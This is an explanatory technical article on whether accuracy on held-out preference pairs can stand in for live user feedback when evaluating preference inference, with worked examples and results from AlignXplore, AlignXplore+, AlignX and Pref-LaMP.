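# Held-out preference pairs as a substitute for live user feedback in evaluating preference inference

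## What a held-out comparison measures and what it stands in for

Preference inference means working out what a particular user likes from their past behaviour. An AI assistant that does this well can answer the same question differently for two people, briefly for one and with worked examples for the other. The behaviour can be posts, ratings or edits, but much of the research uses choices in which the user saw two responses to the same prompt and picked one. In a common design, a language model reads a handful of these choices and writes a preference description, a short text about the user's inferred likes and dislikes. A second model reads the description before it answers.

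Preference inference has worked if the user is satisfied with the answers that follow. The direct test is to generate new answers and ask the user about them. This requires a running system and a patient user for every new version, so researchers usually set aside some of the recorded choices and check whether the inferred preferences predict them.

Suppose a user chose a three-sentence explanation of inflation over a full page, a bare recipe over one with a family story, a direct answer about a visa rule over one that opened by praising her question, and a paragraph on back pain over a bulleted list. From these four choices, a model writes: "Likes short answers that start with the conclusion. Dislikes lists, anecdotes and compliments." A fifth choice was withheld from the model. She had asked why her bread came out dense, and preferred a response that named two likely causes to one that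 offered encouragement and ten tips. That prompt, with its preferred and dispreferred responses, is the held-out pair. A judging model, which is a language model that predicts which of two responses a user would prefer, then receives the description, the prompt and both responses. If it picks the response with the two causes, the inference gets a point.

In this test, the assistant never writes its own answer about the bread, so the user never reads one.

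### True reward, online reward, live feedback and pair accuracy

The true reward, r(x, y), is how good response y to prompt x actually is for the user. It cannot be measured directly. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) call this the golden reward function and treat it as generally inaccessible. Developers instead train a reward model, which gives each response a score meant to predict how much people, or one person, would like it.

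Online reward is the average true reward of the new responses a system generates for the user:

online reward = E[r(x, y)], with x a prompt from the user and y the system's response to x.

This is the quantity that ultimately matters. It depends on what the system writes, so a list of old responses does not contain it.

Live feedback is what real users do or say in reaction to a running system, such as ratings, clicks or edits. It is closer to online reward than any recorded choice, because the user is reacting to the system's own output, but it is only evidence of the true reward. A user may rate medical advice before finding out whether it was right, or leave a bad paragraph unedited because she has given up on it. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, cite several studies in which metrics based on people's preferences favoured length, polish or flattery, sometimes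 with factual errors left in place. So when a held-out test and a live test disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which is closer to the truth.

Pair accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the method scores the preferred response higher. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, define it for one user at a time:

pair accuracy = (number of held-out pairs with score(preferred) > score(dispreferred)) / (number of held-out pairs).

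Conventions differ on ties. Under this strict inequality, a method that gives every response the same score gets 0%. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as half a success, so the same method gets 50%, as random guessing would.

The number of pairs per user is often small. In PRISM, one of the preference datasets that Rezk and colleagues use, the 139 users available for testing personalisation have an average of 14.5 pairs each, and some of those pairs are needed for the inference. Even with 15 pairs reserved for testing, if a method's real accuracy is 70%, its measured accuracy for one user has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Averaging over many users reduces the error, but a good average can hide the users for whom the method fails.

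### Why the records are comparisons, and what the Bradley–Terry model does with them

Scores would be more informative than choices, because a user who rated every response on a scale with a fixed meaning would supply something close to the true reward. But researchers usually work with pairs because, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) explain in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, it is often far easier to express a preference than to assign a calibrated score. Two people who like a response equally may score it differently, and one person's scoring may drift over an afternoon. According to Whitfill and Slocum, earlier researchers avoided numerical ratings because they feared noise, poor calibration and the mental load on annotators.

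To get from choices back to something like a reward, most work relies on a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward and that the user's choice is partly random:

P(user prefers y to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When the rewards are equal, the user picks each response half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of being picked, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 5 gives it more than 99%. If choices arise this way, even a scorer that used the exact true reward would on average match only 73% of the recorded choices on pairs with a gap of 1.

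Fitting the model means searching for scores that make the observed choices probable, which amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward. Only differences enter the formula. Add 10 to the reward of both responses and the 10 cancels:

(r(x, y) + 10) − (r(x, y′) + 10) = r(x, y) − r(x, y′).

The choices therefore fix rewards only up to an added constant, which may differ from prompt to prompt because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a popular way of training language models on preference pairs, describes this as a well-known gap in the preference model and proves that reward functions differing only by such a constant produce the same choice probabilities.

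The constant doesn't affect a comparison of how well two systems serve a user on the same prompts, because it raises both averages equally. But preference pairs can't show whether the user is satisfied at all, since a person who picks the less bad of two useless answers leaves the same kind of record as one who picks the better of two excellent answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore advises against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility. It recommends checking the model's held-out pair accuracy, its calibration, and its effect on later behaviour.

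The model can also be wrong about how people choose. For example, it cannot represent a user who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Pukdee and colleagues show that in such cases the fit converges on the closest probabilities the Bradley–Terry form allows, giving more weight to pairs that occur more often in the data. The fitted scores may therefore summarize common comparisons reasonably well but be a poor guide to rare ones.

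Pair accuracy needs none of this, since it only counts correct rankings. But it ignores how far apart the two scores are, and this is its weak point in the one situation where the test comes closest to measuring what live user feedback would.

### The case in which the test is exact

Imagine a system that never writes anything. For each prompt it has the two recorded responses, and it shows the user whichever one it scores higher. For a given pair, let b be the true reward of the dispreferred response, let g be the gap between the two rewards, and let c equal 1 if the method ranks the pair correctly and 0 if it does not. After a wrong ranking the user receives b, and after a right one b + g. The expression b + g × c covers both, so over all the pairs

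expected reward = mean(b) + mean(g × c).

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of whether two quantities rise and fall together. Hence

expected reward = mean(b) + mean(g) × pair accuracy + cov(g, c).

The first two averages, mean(b) and mean(g), depend only on the recorded pairs, so they are the same for every method under test. If the size of the gap is uncorrelated with whether the method gets the pair right, the covariance is zero and expected reward is linear in pair accuracy. Ten more points of accuracy then raise expected reward by a tenth of the average gap. If the two are correlated, accuracy can rise while expected reward falls.

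One method can rank more pairs correctly than another and still gain less. Suppose the gap between the preferred and dispreferred responses is 5 in two of ten pairs and 1 in the other eight. A perfect method then gains 18 over always showing the dispreferred response. Method A ranks eight pairs correctly but misses the two with large gaps, so it gains 8. Method B ranks only seven correctly, but the three it misses have small gaps, so it gains 15.

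| Method | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward lost to wrong rankings | Average gain per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 10 | 0.8 |
| B | 7 of 10 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Coin toss (expected) | 5 of 10 | 9 | 0.9 |

B has the lower accuracy and the better result by a wide margin. A, at 80%, does slightly worse than tossing a coin.

Economists and statisticians face a problem with the same structure when they decide whom to treat. A rule that assigns each patient to a drug or to no drug has to get the sign of the drug's effect right, and a wrong sign matters more where the effect is large. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) therefore describes the task as classification in which each case has its own penalty for error. *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* (2021) treats minimising the weighted error as equivalent to maximising total welfare, under suitable conditions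 on the data. A trial records how the patients fared, so a statistician can estimate the size of the effect and weight errors accordingly. Held-out pairs lack these weights because a recorded choice shows which option the user preferred but not by how much.

Method A's pattern of errors is probably uncommon. When one response is much better for the user, she chooses more consistently and the difference is probably easier for a model to detect, so most methods should make most of their mistakes on pairs where a mistake does little harm. But a method could make the same kind of errors as method A if it misses something important about the user. For example, a preference description might capture her taste in tone and length but omit her nut allergy. It would rank nearly every pair correctly and fail on the few where a recipe contains nuts.

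Whitfill and Slocum base their argument on a similar example, with three prompts instead of ten pairs. One model wins two prompts through small improvements worth 0.2 each. The other wins only one, but it does so by removing a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, so counting wins selects the wrong model. They then prove that no training method that uses only the ranking of responses can pick the most preferred model for every possible set of preferences and every set of candidate models. Their worst-case proof constructs an example of failure but does not establish how often such failures occur in practice.

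The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of the gap between two responses from how lopsided people's choices are, but lopsided choices don't show that the difference is important. Nearly everyone will prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with it, and nearly everyone will prefer correct health information to harmful misinformation. The choice frequencies are almost identical, though the stakes are much higher in the second case. Preference datasets also typically contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, so there is no frequency to observe.

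Annotators can record the size of a preference, at least roughly. Whitfill and Slocum had five annotators state how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one, for more than 25,000 pairs. The annotators reported that this made each judgement about 6 to 10% slower. The amounts vary a great deal. In one pair with a high value, 6.34, the dispreferred response to a question about data structures was only a spreadsheet error code, while in a pair with a value of 0.13 both responses explained the term "nuclear family" and differed mainly in manner. A model trained on the stated amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on order alone, but only the first model had trained on the kind of number being predicted, and nobody actually paid anything. The spread of the amounts is more useful here because it makes it hard to believe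 that all gaps are about equal.

*ResponseRank* (2025) trained reward models on the strength of preferences as well as their order, in three simulated movement tasks and a driving task. The resulting policies generally improved, but the reward models also became more accurate, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from knowing the strength of preferences and how much from ranking better. In addition, the strength signal came from the simulator's real returns, and a user's recorded choices contain nothing equivalent.

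### Six assumptions between pair accuracy and online reward

A deployed assistant writes new responses to new prompts. Its accuracy on held-out pairs shows that its online reward is high, or higher than a competitor's, only if all of the following assumptions hold.

1. The label reflects the user's true preference. People misread, hurry and change their minds, and Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, put the accuracy ceiling of some older test sets at 60 to 70% because annotators disagreed with one another.

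2. The recorded responses resemble those the system will generate. Some pairs in RewardBench, the test collection that Lambert and colleagues assembled, set a response from GPT-4 Turbo against one from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model. A method can separate those two and be helpless before two drafts from the same strong model.

3. Ranking well implies generating well. A judging model can recognise that the user in the bread example wants a short answer, and the assistant can still write a short answer that is wrong. There is a subtler problem when a reward model serves as a training signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training goes slowly if the reward model gives the system's responses nearly identical scores, and pair accuracy does not register this: scores of 0.501 and 0.500 in the right order count as a full success.

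4. Order is enough without size. This holds when all gaps are similar, or when a method's mistakes fall on large and small gaps alike. Neither condition can be checked from the choices themselves.

5. The user and the prompts have not changed. A beginner who wanted every line of code explained in January may find the same explanations tiresome by June. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) lists the drift of preferences over time among the unsolved difficulties of inferring them. The prompts drift too, since someone whose recorded choices concern recipes may turn up with a tax question.

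6. The system does not itself change the user. An assistant that always answers briefly may teach its user to ask smaller questions, or to stop expecting reasons. It also decides which responses she sees from then on, and *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that an optimised system can in this way alter which comparisons arise later. The held-out pairs date from before any of this happened.

It is hard to tell which assumption has failed with real users, because their true reward can't be observed. Wen and colleagues therefore used reward models in place of users. They trained ten reward models on the same kind of data, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. In each of the 90 combinations, one model served as the true reward and another as the imperfect proxy. They measured the proxy's pair accuracy on RewardBench, then used the proxy to improve a language model both by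 best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, and by PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the language model's weights. The outcome was the improved model's gain as a share of the gain from optimising the true reward directly.

In this set-up the stand-in user's preferences are known, never drift and do not respond to the system, and the main experiment used the same prompts for both measurements, so most of the ways a live user could make the prediction fail are absent. The rank correlation between pair accuracy and outcome (Spearman's rho, where 1 means that both measures rank the items identically) was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. The paper's summary calls the relationship weak, which seems a little harsh for 0.75. But the ten models differed by design in how corrupted their training data was, and rank correlations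 tend to be higher when models vary widely in quality than when they are close. Proxies of similar accuracy led to quite different outcomes, and two published methods under comparison usually differ by only a few points.

In variations on the experiment, drawing the recorded responses from the model being optimised did not consistently strengthen the correlation. The quality of the responses mattered more. For best-of-N sampling, accuracy predicted the outcome better when the preferred responses were of medium quality and the rejected ones were worse. For PPO, which optimises the model more strongly, accuracy was a better predictor when the test pairs compared high-quality responses with medium-quality ones. Useful pairs seem to contain responses in the quality range where the system will have to tell better from worse.

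Changing the prompts weakened the correlation more. Under best-of-N sampling, accuracy on mathematics pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics prompts, compared with only 0.24 for accuracy on programming pairs. Under PPO, matching the subject no longer helped, and the correlation between accuracy on mathematics pairs and mathematics outcomes was only 0.15. Recording more than two responses per prompt did help, even when Wen and colleagues held the annotation budget fixed.

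## AlignXplore: replacing the user's reaction with a recorded choice

AlignXplore is a language model with 7 billion parameters that reads four of a user's recorded choices, reasons about them at length and writes a description of the user's preferences. The May 2025 paper that introduced it defines both the ideal reward for a description and the more practical one actually used.

The ideal is the online reward. For a new prompt x from user U and a description d, it is

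R_online = E[Align(o, U)], with o a response that the assistant writes after reading x and d.

Align(o, U) corresponds to the true reward r(x, o). The researchers considered it too costly to collect users' reactions to new responses.

Their replacement needs only a held-out pair, in which the user preferred response y to response y′:

R_offline = 1 if score(y | x, d) > score(y′ | x, d), and 0 otherwise.

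A description also gets 0 if the model's output breaks the required format. Apart from that condition, the average of R_offline over many pairs is pair accuracy. The formula no longer includes the assistant's own response o. A model has to supply the scores, and the researchers tried two ways of getting them.

In the judging version, the score of each response is the probability that a judging model gives to its being the preferred one.

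In the generating version, nobody asks a model for an opinion. The score is the amount by which the description raises the log-probability that an assistant would write the response:

score(y | x, d) = log P(y | x, d) − log P(y | x).

For the user who preferred two likely causes of dense bread to encouragement and ten tips, suppose the description raises the log-probability of the short response from −60 to −52 and that of the long one from −240 to −235. The short response gains 8 and the long one gains 5, so the description scores 1. The score compares gains rather than raw log-probabilities because every extra word lowers the probability of the whole text, so a raw comparison would nearly always favour the shorter response.

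### What live training would have required

AlignXplore's training had two stages. First, a larger language model wrote reasoning and descriptions for recorded choices, and the researchers kept only those whose description predicted the held-out choice. This stage used 3,980 instances. The second stage was reinforcement learning on another 7,000. AlignXplore wrote four descriptions for each instance, and each description scored 0 or 1 under the judging version. The algorithm made a description more likely if it scored above the average of the four.

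With live feedback, each of those descriptions would have needed at least one new response and one reaction to it. A single pass through the data would have required 7,000 × 4 = 28,000 reactions, or 467 hours of users' time at a minute each. A hired annotator could not have supplied them, because each reaction had to show whether the response suited the particular user whose choices the description summarises. The training run handled 128 instances at a time, so training would also have had to wait for 512 user reactions before each of about 55 updates.

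Evaluating with live users would have required more reactions than the training did. The main comparison covers 16 methods and variants on about 4,800 test examples, or roughly 77,000 reactions. With recorded pairs, the researchers needed only computing time and could repeat the evaluation whenever they changed the method.

### How far the score depends on the judge

The researchers used two test sets. The AlignX test set has 3,000 examples covering 90 dimensions of preference, from a liking for concise communication to an interest in camping. P-Soups has 1,800 examples and covers only expertise, informativeness and style. For each of these, it has equal numbers of examples of users who want more and users who want less. The researchers trained AlignXplore on other examples from AlignX but none from P-Soups.

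In the main results, the judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model. On AlignX, it picked the preferred response in 51.37% of pairs without a description of the user and in 65.33% with AlignXplore's description. With 3,000 pairs, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the improvement. But the judge reached only 64.63% with the correct description that the benchmark supplies for each example, even though a description inferred from four choices can hardly be more accurate than the correct one.

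The oddity disappears with stronger judges. The researchers gave the same descriptions to QwQ-32B and to DeepSeek-R1, two much larger reasoning models, and measured pair accuracy on AlignX again:

| What the judge received | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as judge | QwQ-32B as judge | DeepSeek-R1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four recorded choices, unprocessed | 50.33% | 49.03% | 50.12% |
| Description by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 56.33% | 56.90% | 58.15% |
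| Description by AlignXplore's base model | 57.63% | 58.70% | 59.61% |
| Description by AlignXplore | 65.33% | 68.53% | 67.59% |
| Description by DeepSeek-R1 | 70.47% | 73.73% | 74.00% |
| The benchmark's correct description | 64.63% | 74.30% | 78.97% |

The correct description, unchanged, gains more than 14 points when DeepSeek-R1 replaces the small judge. AlignXplore's description goes from slightly better than the correct one to 11 points worse. The researchers note that an accurate description can still work badly with a particular model, which fits these numbers. So a pair accuracy of 65% measures the description and the judge together, and it isn't comparable with a 65% from a paper that used a different judge.

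The order of the methods is much more stable across judges than their scores. All three judges rank AlignXplore above its base model and the base model above Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The choice of judge seems to matter less if the goal is only to find the best of several inference methods, at least when the methods are several points apart.

In the table's top row, DeepSeek-R1 does no better judging directly from the four recorded choices than without them, yet it reaches 74% when given the description it writes from those choices. The form in which the judge receives the evidence evidently matters too.

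### Pairs with a preference of their own

On AlignX, a judge without a description picks the preferred response about half the time. On P-Soups, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without a description picked it in 45.85% of the informativeness pairs, 36% of the expertise pairs and 17% of the style pairs. A judge with no information and no inclination of its own would be right about half the time, so the style result shows that this model leaned towards the responses marked as dispreferred.

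Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) found something similar with a different score in *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, the paper that introduced the AlignX dataset. They measured how strongly a model's log-probabilities favour the preferred response, relative to a reference model's. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 22% on the style pairs, even with four of the user's other choices in its prompt. The low figure therefore does not depend on asking the model for a verdict.

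If the pairs do go against the judge's general taste, reversing every label should make them easier. The AlignXplore paper reports a test with the labels reversed in both the user's past choices and the test pairs. On P-Soups as a whole, accuracy rose by 8.6 points for AlignXplore, 9 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 16.6 for AlignXplore's base model. However, accuracy with the correct description fell by 13.8 points, so general taste cannot be the whole explanation.

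Pair accuracy therefore needs to be reported with the no-description score. AlignXplore reached 69.67% on style, a gain of 53 points over no description, and 54.32% on informativeness, a gain of 8. The gains differ far more than the accuracies do. On pairs where most people would choose the same response, a method could also score 80% without having learned anything about the user.

### Two offline rewards that disagree

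The judging and generating versions are meant to approximate the same online reward. Applied to the same descriptions and pairs, they give very different numbers:

| What the model received | AlignX, judging | AlignX, generating | P-Soups, judging | P-Soups, generating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four recorded choices | 50.33% | 48.13% | 38.12% | 69.49% |
| Description by AlignXplore | 65.33% | 49.30% | 62.61% | 78.98% |
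| Description by DeepSeek-R1 | 70.47% | 50.65% | 70.44% | 80.42% |
| The correct description | 64.63% | 53.03% | 81.20% | 86.92% |

On AlignX, AlignXplore's description predicts 65.33% of choices when a model judges and 49.30% when the score comes from log-probabilities. Even the correct description gets only 53.03% with log-probabilities, which leaves very little room for any method to show an improvement. The 49.30% alone therefore doesn't show that the inference failed.

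The researchers blame the generating reward, which they consider noisy because the probability of a text depends on its fluency and length as well as on whether it suits the user, and because the model did not write the recorded responses itself. They add that using responses sampled from the model might help, but would again require expensive feedback from users. In training, the generating reward stayed around 50%, while the judging reward rose steadily. Even when measured by the generating reward, a version of AlignXplore trained on it was no better than the version trained on the judging reward, scoring 49.40% against 49.30% on AlignX and 71.82% against 78.98% on P-Soups.

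Their explanation is plausible for AlignX, where most responses are Reddit comments. An AI assistant would rarely write a sarcastic forum comment whatever the description said, so small changes in a tiny probability decide the result. On P-Soups, which Li and colleagues class as synthetic data, the figures are higher for the generating version than for the judging one, which would make sense if the responses there are closer to what the assistant writes.

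Neither version has been compared with real users here, so the better training signal is not necessarily the better measure of satisfaction.

### GPT-4 in the user's place

AlignXplore also includes what it calls an online evaluation, though no users took part. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote new responses to each prompt with the help of descriptions from different models. GPT-4 was given the benchmark's correct preferences and judged which of two responses matched them better, on 400 randomly chosen test cases from each benchmark.

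The researchers compared descriptions from AlignXplore, its base model and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way. On AlignX, AlignXplore beat the base model in 57% of comparisons and Qwen in 63%, and the base model beat Qwen in 57%. The ranking by pair accuracy was the same, with AlignXplore at 65.33%, the base model at 57.63% and Qwen at 56.33%. On P-Soups, AlignXplore again ranked first on both measures, but Qwen ranked above the base model. AlignXplore won 57.67% of comparisons against Qwen and 53.33% against the base model, and Qwen won 51.33% against the base model. Pair accuracies were 62.61% for AlignXplore, 59.33% for Qwen and 51.22% for the base model.

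The win rates and pair accuracy rank the three models in the same order on both benchmarks. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because three models can match in order by chance one time in six. The standard error of a win rate from 400 comparisons is also about 2.5 points, so both of the closer results on P-Soups could be ties. Larger gaps in accuracy also don't correspond to larger gaps in win rate. A 1.3-point accuracy gap between the base model and Qwen goes with a clear win on AlignX, whereas an 8-point gap goes with a near-tie on P-Soups.

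In a similar comparison, Li and colleagues trained two versions of a personalised model, AlignXpert. One reads the user's recorded choices directly, and the other first converts them into a list of preferences along the 90 dimensions. On PRISM, which consists of real people's choices between responses from language models, the direct version had a log-probability accuracy of 76.69% and the other 52.43%. But GPT-4, given the user's other choices, preferred the less accurate version's answers in 71.62% of the comparisons where it picked a winner.

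The win rate excludes ties, and 71.62% matches 53 wins out of 74, so there may have been far fewer decided comparisons than the 400 examples sampled. Even with only 74, the result would be hard to attribute to chance. GPT-4, simulating the user, preferred the version with the higher accuracy on AlignX and on a dataset about general qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. On P-Soups the two versions were practically equal in accuracy. On PRISM, GPT-4 and the recorded choices cannot both be right, and it is unclear which came closer to what the users would have said about the new answers.

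### The users in AlignX do not exist

Li and colleagues assembled the users in AlignX from other people's comments, so the question of what a user would have said has no answer. About 93% of the dataset's 1.3 million examples come from Reddit. The posts and comments are real, but people wrote the comments to each other, not to an AI system.

1. A language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, rates each comment under a post on the 90 dimensions. It might mark a comment as showing low agreeableness, for instance, or as giving no indication either way.

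2. An algorithm sorts the comments under the post into three clusters with similar ratings. It draws two clusters at random and takes one comment from each. The first becomes the preferred response and the second the dispreferred one.

3. The algorithm searches other posts for pairs in which the preferred comment resembles the preferred comment from step 2, and the dispreferred one resembles its counterpart. It keeps a set of pairs that point in the same direction on at least one dimension. These become the user's past choices.

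No person made any of the choices recorded in AlignX. The algorithm starts with the held-out pair and builds a user history to match it, whereas in an ordinary record the history comes first and the held-out choice follows from the same person's taste.

Li and colleagues illustrate the data with a parent who asks for advice about a ten-year-old daughter with ADHD, dyslexia and a love of theatre. The preferred response tells the parent to get professional help and not to expect miracles from strangers on the internet. The dispreferred one is warm and practical. The label records the preference of a constructed "User A", a young executive with low agreeableness, and doesn't take into account the parent's view of the two replies.

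AlignXplore's 65.33% is good evidence that the model can find a pattern in four comparisons and apply it to a fifth, which is a real part of preference inference and one that most of the models tested do badly. But the pattern is in another language model's ratings. There is no user who could have misclicked, changed her mind or disagreed with the label, so the assumption that the label reflects the user's true preference holds by definition. For the same reason, no budget could have bought live reactions for the 28,000 training examples.

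Li and colleagues describe AlignX as mainly a testbed and say that it lacks a substantial amount of real interaction between users and language models. Human auditors gave 500 of the dataset's generated user profiles an average score of 8.82 out of 10 for qualities such as consistency and groundedness in the data. The audit supports the quality of the text, but it could not test whether a person with a given profile would choose the response marked as preferred.

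The profiles need separate caution because a language model wrote each one by comparing the preferred and dispreferred responses in the same pair that the profile later helps to predict. The best version of AlignXpert reached 91.44% with these profiles, while neither version got above 60% with past choices. The higher figure therefore owes more to the profiles revealing the answer than to inference. *POPI* (2025), which also trains a model to write preference summaries, reports a similar contrast on AlignX. When its summaries went to a response model without further training, they brought significant gains over no personalisation for profiles and for mixed sources, but accuracy stayed between 50 and 51% for past choices or past comments alone. AlignXplore received only past choices, so its result does not benefit from this leak.

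### AlignXplore+: finer rewards from the same kind of record

In January 2026, an overlapping team presented a successor, AlignXplore+, in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026). It still scores descriptions against recorded choices, but with a different reward and a wider range of data. The team trained it on AlignX, clicks from the news dataset MIND, and book data from Amazon. The last two come from real people.

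The new reward is the probability that a judging model gives to the user's actual choice:

reward(d) = P(judge picks y over y′ | x, d).

A yes-or-no reward ignores the margin, as pair accuracy does, and wastes training examples. If all four descriptions of a user succeed or all four fail, their rewards all equal the group average, and the algorithm learns nothing from that user. If each description independently had a 65% chance of success, this would happen in 19% of cases. It probably happens more often in practice because descriptions of the same user tend to succeed or fail together. The judge's probabilities rarely tie exactly, but they measure its confidence, which can be high even when the user's preference is weak.

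AlignXplore+ can also update a description as new choices arrive, and its training rewards early descriptions that lead to good updates. The model first writes four descriptions from the early part of a user's history. One is picked at random, and the model uses it and the later choices to write four updated versions. The reward for an early description is the probability assigned to the user's next choice given that description, plus a discounted average of the rewards for the updates. If that probability is 0.7, the updates' rewards average 0.8 and the discount factor is 0.5, the total is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.1.

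Giving a description credit for later updates favours descriptions that are useful to build on. When Liu and colleagues removed this credit, accuracy on AlignX fell from 73.67% to 71.03% in tests where the model read the history in two parts. It fell by about half as much when the model read everything at once. The method may therefore help when preferences drift. But the later choices also come from the old record, so users did not make them in response to anything AlignXplore+ generated.

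Live training would have been even less realistic than before. The reinforcement-learning stage used 112,161 instances, and eight descriptions for each would have required close to 900,000 reactions. Liu and colleagues also selected these instances for predictability, keeping only choices from AlignX and MIND to which a small model fine-tuned on the data gave a probability of at least 98%. This removes noise, but with real users it could also remove the choices that distinguish a person from others.

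The team acknowledges that it has not deployed AlignXplore+ in production and does not know how robust the system is over very long histories. One of its nine benchmarks, HiCUPID, does require the assistant to write a personalised response to a user after a long conversation, and an automatic evaluator scores that response. The table lists those scores beside accuracy on AlignX and on recorded choices between films (MovieLens).

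| Method | MovieLens choices | AlignX pairs | HiCUPID generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Qwen3-8B, reading the full history | 88.57% | 59.63% | 47.02 |
| TALLRec, reading the full history | 97.90% | 66.30% | 47.41 |
| Description by AlignXplore's base model | 70.30% | 54.03% | 60.01 |
| Description by AlignXplore | 69.93% | 66.60% | 53.50 |
| Description by untuned Qwen3-8B | 75.13% | 62.73% | 60.05 |
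| Description by AlignXplore+ | 75.80% | 75.03% | 62.42 |

TALLRec is a recommendation method that fine-tunes a language model, here Qwen3-8B, to predict choices directly from the user's history, without writing a description. It predicts film choices almost perfectly, 9 points better than the untuned model, but its responses score practically the same as the untuned model's. AlignXplore+ is 22 points worse than TALLRec at predicting film choices and 15 points better on HiCUPID. These results show that a near-perfect score on recorded choices can guarantee little about performance on another task. They do not isolate the effect of moving from ranking to writing, because the films and conversations also differ in subject and users.

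AlignXplore's own scores are more troubling because they can be compared directly with those of its base model. Training for pair accuracy raised the score on AlignX by more than 12 points and also raised the scores on all three parts of P-Soups, but it lowered the score on HiCUPID from 60.01 to 53.50. Unfamiliar input does not easily explain the drop. AlignXplore learned from pairs and HiCUPID uses conversations, but PersonaMem also uses conversations, and AlignXplore improved on its base model there, from 49.28% to 53.98%. The task in PersonaMem is to select a response, so training may have taught AlignXplore to write descriptions that help a judge decide between two texts but leave out details that a writer needs.

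AlignXplore+ was trained on the same kind of signal but did not show the same loss. Its descriptions scored about 12 points higher on AlignX and a little over 2 points higher on HiCUPID than those of the untuned Qwen3-8B it started from.

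## Pref-LaMP: does ranking responses well lead to writing them well?

The AlignXplore results suggest that a method can get better at picking responses without getting better at writing them, but picking and writing were tested on different tasks and different users. Rezk and colleagues built a dataset, Pref-LaMP, to measure both for the same people. They concluded that pair accuracy "fails catastrophically" as a criterion for choosing a personalised reward model. Their evidence is convincing for one way of using a reward model, but much weaker as a case against pair accuracy in general.

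### Steering a language model token by token

A reward model scores text but doesn't write any, so a developer needs a way to use its scores to produce responses. Rezk and colleagues argue that training a separate language model for every user would cost too much and that best-of-N sampling would be too slow, so they study reward-guided decoding. This method uses one language model for all users and steers it with each user's reward model as it writes.

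A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Reward-guided decoding takes the most probable tokens, calculates a score for each, and adds the token with the highest score to the text:

score(token) = log P(token | prompt, text so far) + λ × reward(token | prompt, text so far).

The weight λ determines how much the reward counts against the language model's own inclination. Suppose the assistant is about to answer the user who wanted two likely causes of her dense bread and no compliments. These could be the numbers for its first word:

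| First word | Probability | Log-probability | Reward | Score if λ = 1 | Score if λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Great" | 67% | −0.4 | −1 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| "Two" | 20% | −1.6 | +1 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| "Dense" | 8% | −2.5 | +0.5 | −2.0 | −2.4 |

With λ = 1, the response starts with "Two", which may continue as "Two likely causes". With λ = 0.2, the reward is too weak to change the response, so she gets the compliment.

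In this example, the reward model has to rate a response that is only one word long so far. Most reward models learn from complete responses, so they may rate fragments inaccurately even if they rank complete responses well.

Rezk and colleagues used three measures. Reward-model accuracy is ordinary pair accuracy, with the reward model scoring two complete responses. Policy accuracy is the pair accuracy of the combined score that steers the writing. To calculate it, they add up the score over all the tokens of a recorded response y:

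s(y | x) = Σ [log P(token | x, text so far) + λ × reward(token | x, text so far)].

Policy accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which s is higher for the preferred response. Like AlignXplore's generating reward, it relies on the probability of recorded responses, so the system doesn't write anything new. For the last measure, the system writes a response, and an automatic metric compares it with what the user wrote for the same prompt. The main metric is ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the two texts share, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

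### How a good ranking gets lost

The TLDR dataset contains people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Rezk and colleagues trained reward models on about 2,100 pairs from each of ten users, then adapted them to 31 new users with 100 pairs each. The reward models had 135 million parameters and the language models they steered had between 135 million and 1.7 billion, all very small by current standards.

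| Reward model | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy, 135M | Policy accuracy, 360M | Policy accuracy, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRE | 82.56% | 81.09% | 81.09% | 81.01% |
| MPU | 76.76% | 49.96% | 54.36% | 55.12% |
| VPL | 68.67% | 59.78% | 60.40% | 60.67% |
| PReF | 65.27% | 46.68% | 49.56% | 49.65% |
| Shared by all users | 73.67% | 58.80% | 59.58% | 60.34% |
| None | – | 62.00% | 61.57% | 64.60% |

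LoRE learns a few basic reward functions for all users and a personal set of weights for combining them. Its accuracy at recognising the response a user preferred drops very little when it is used to steer a language model. The accuracy of MPU, which gives each user a small network, falls from 77% to little better than chance. The unguided language model gets 62 to 65%, so adding MPU's reward makes it less accurate.

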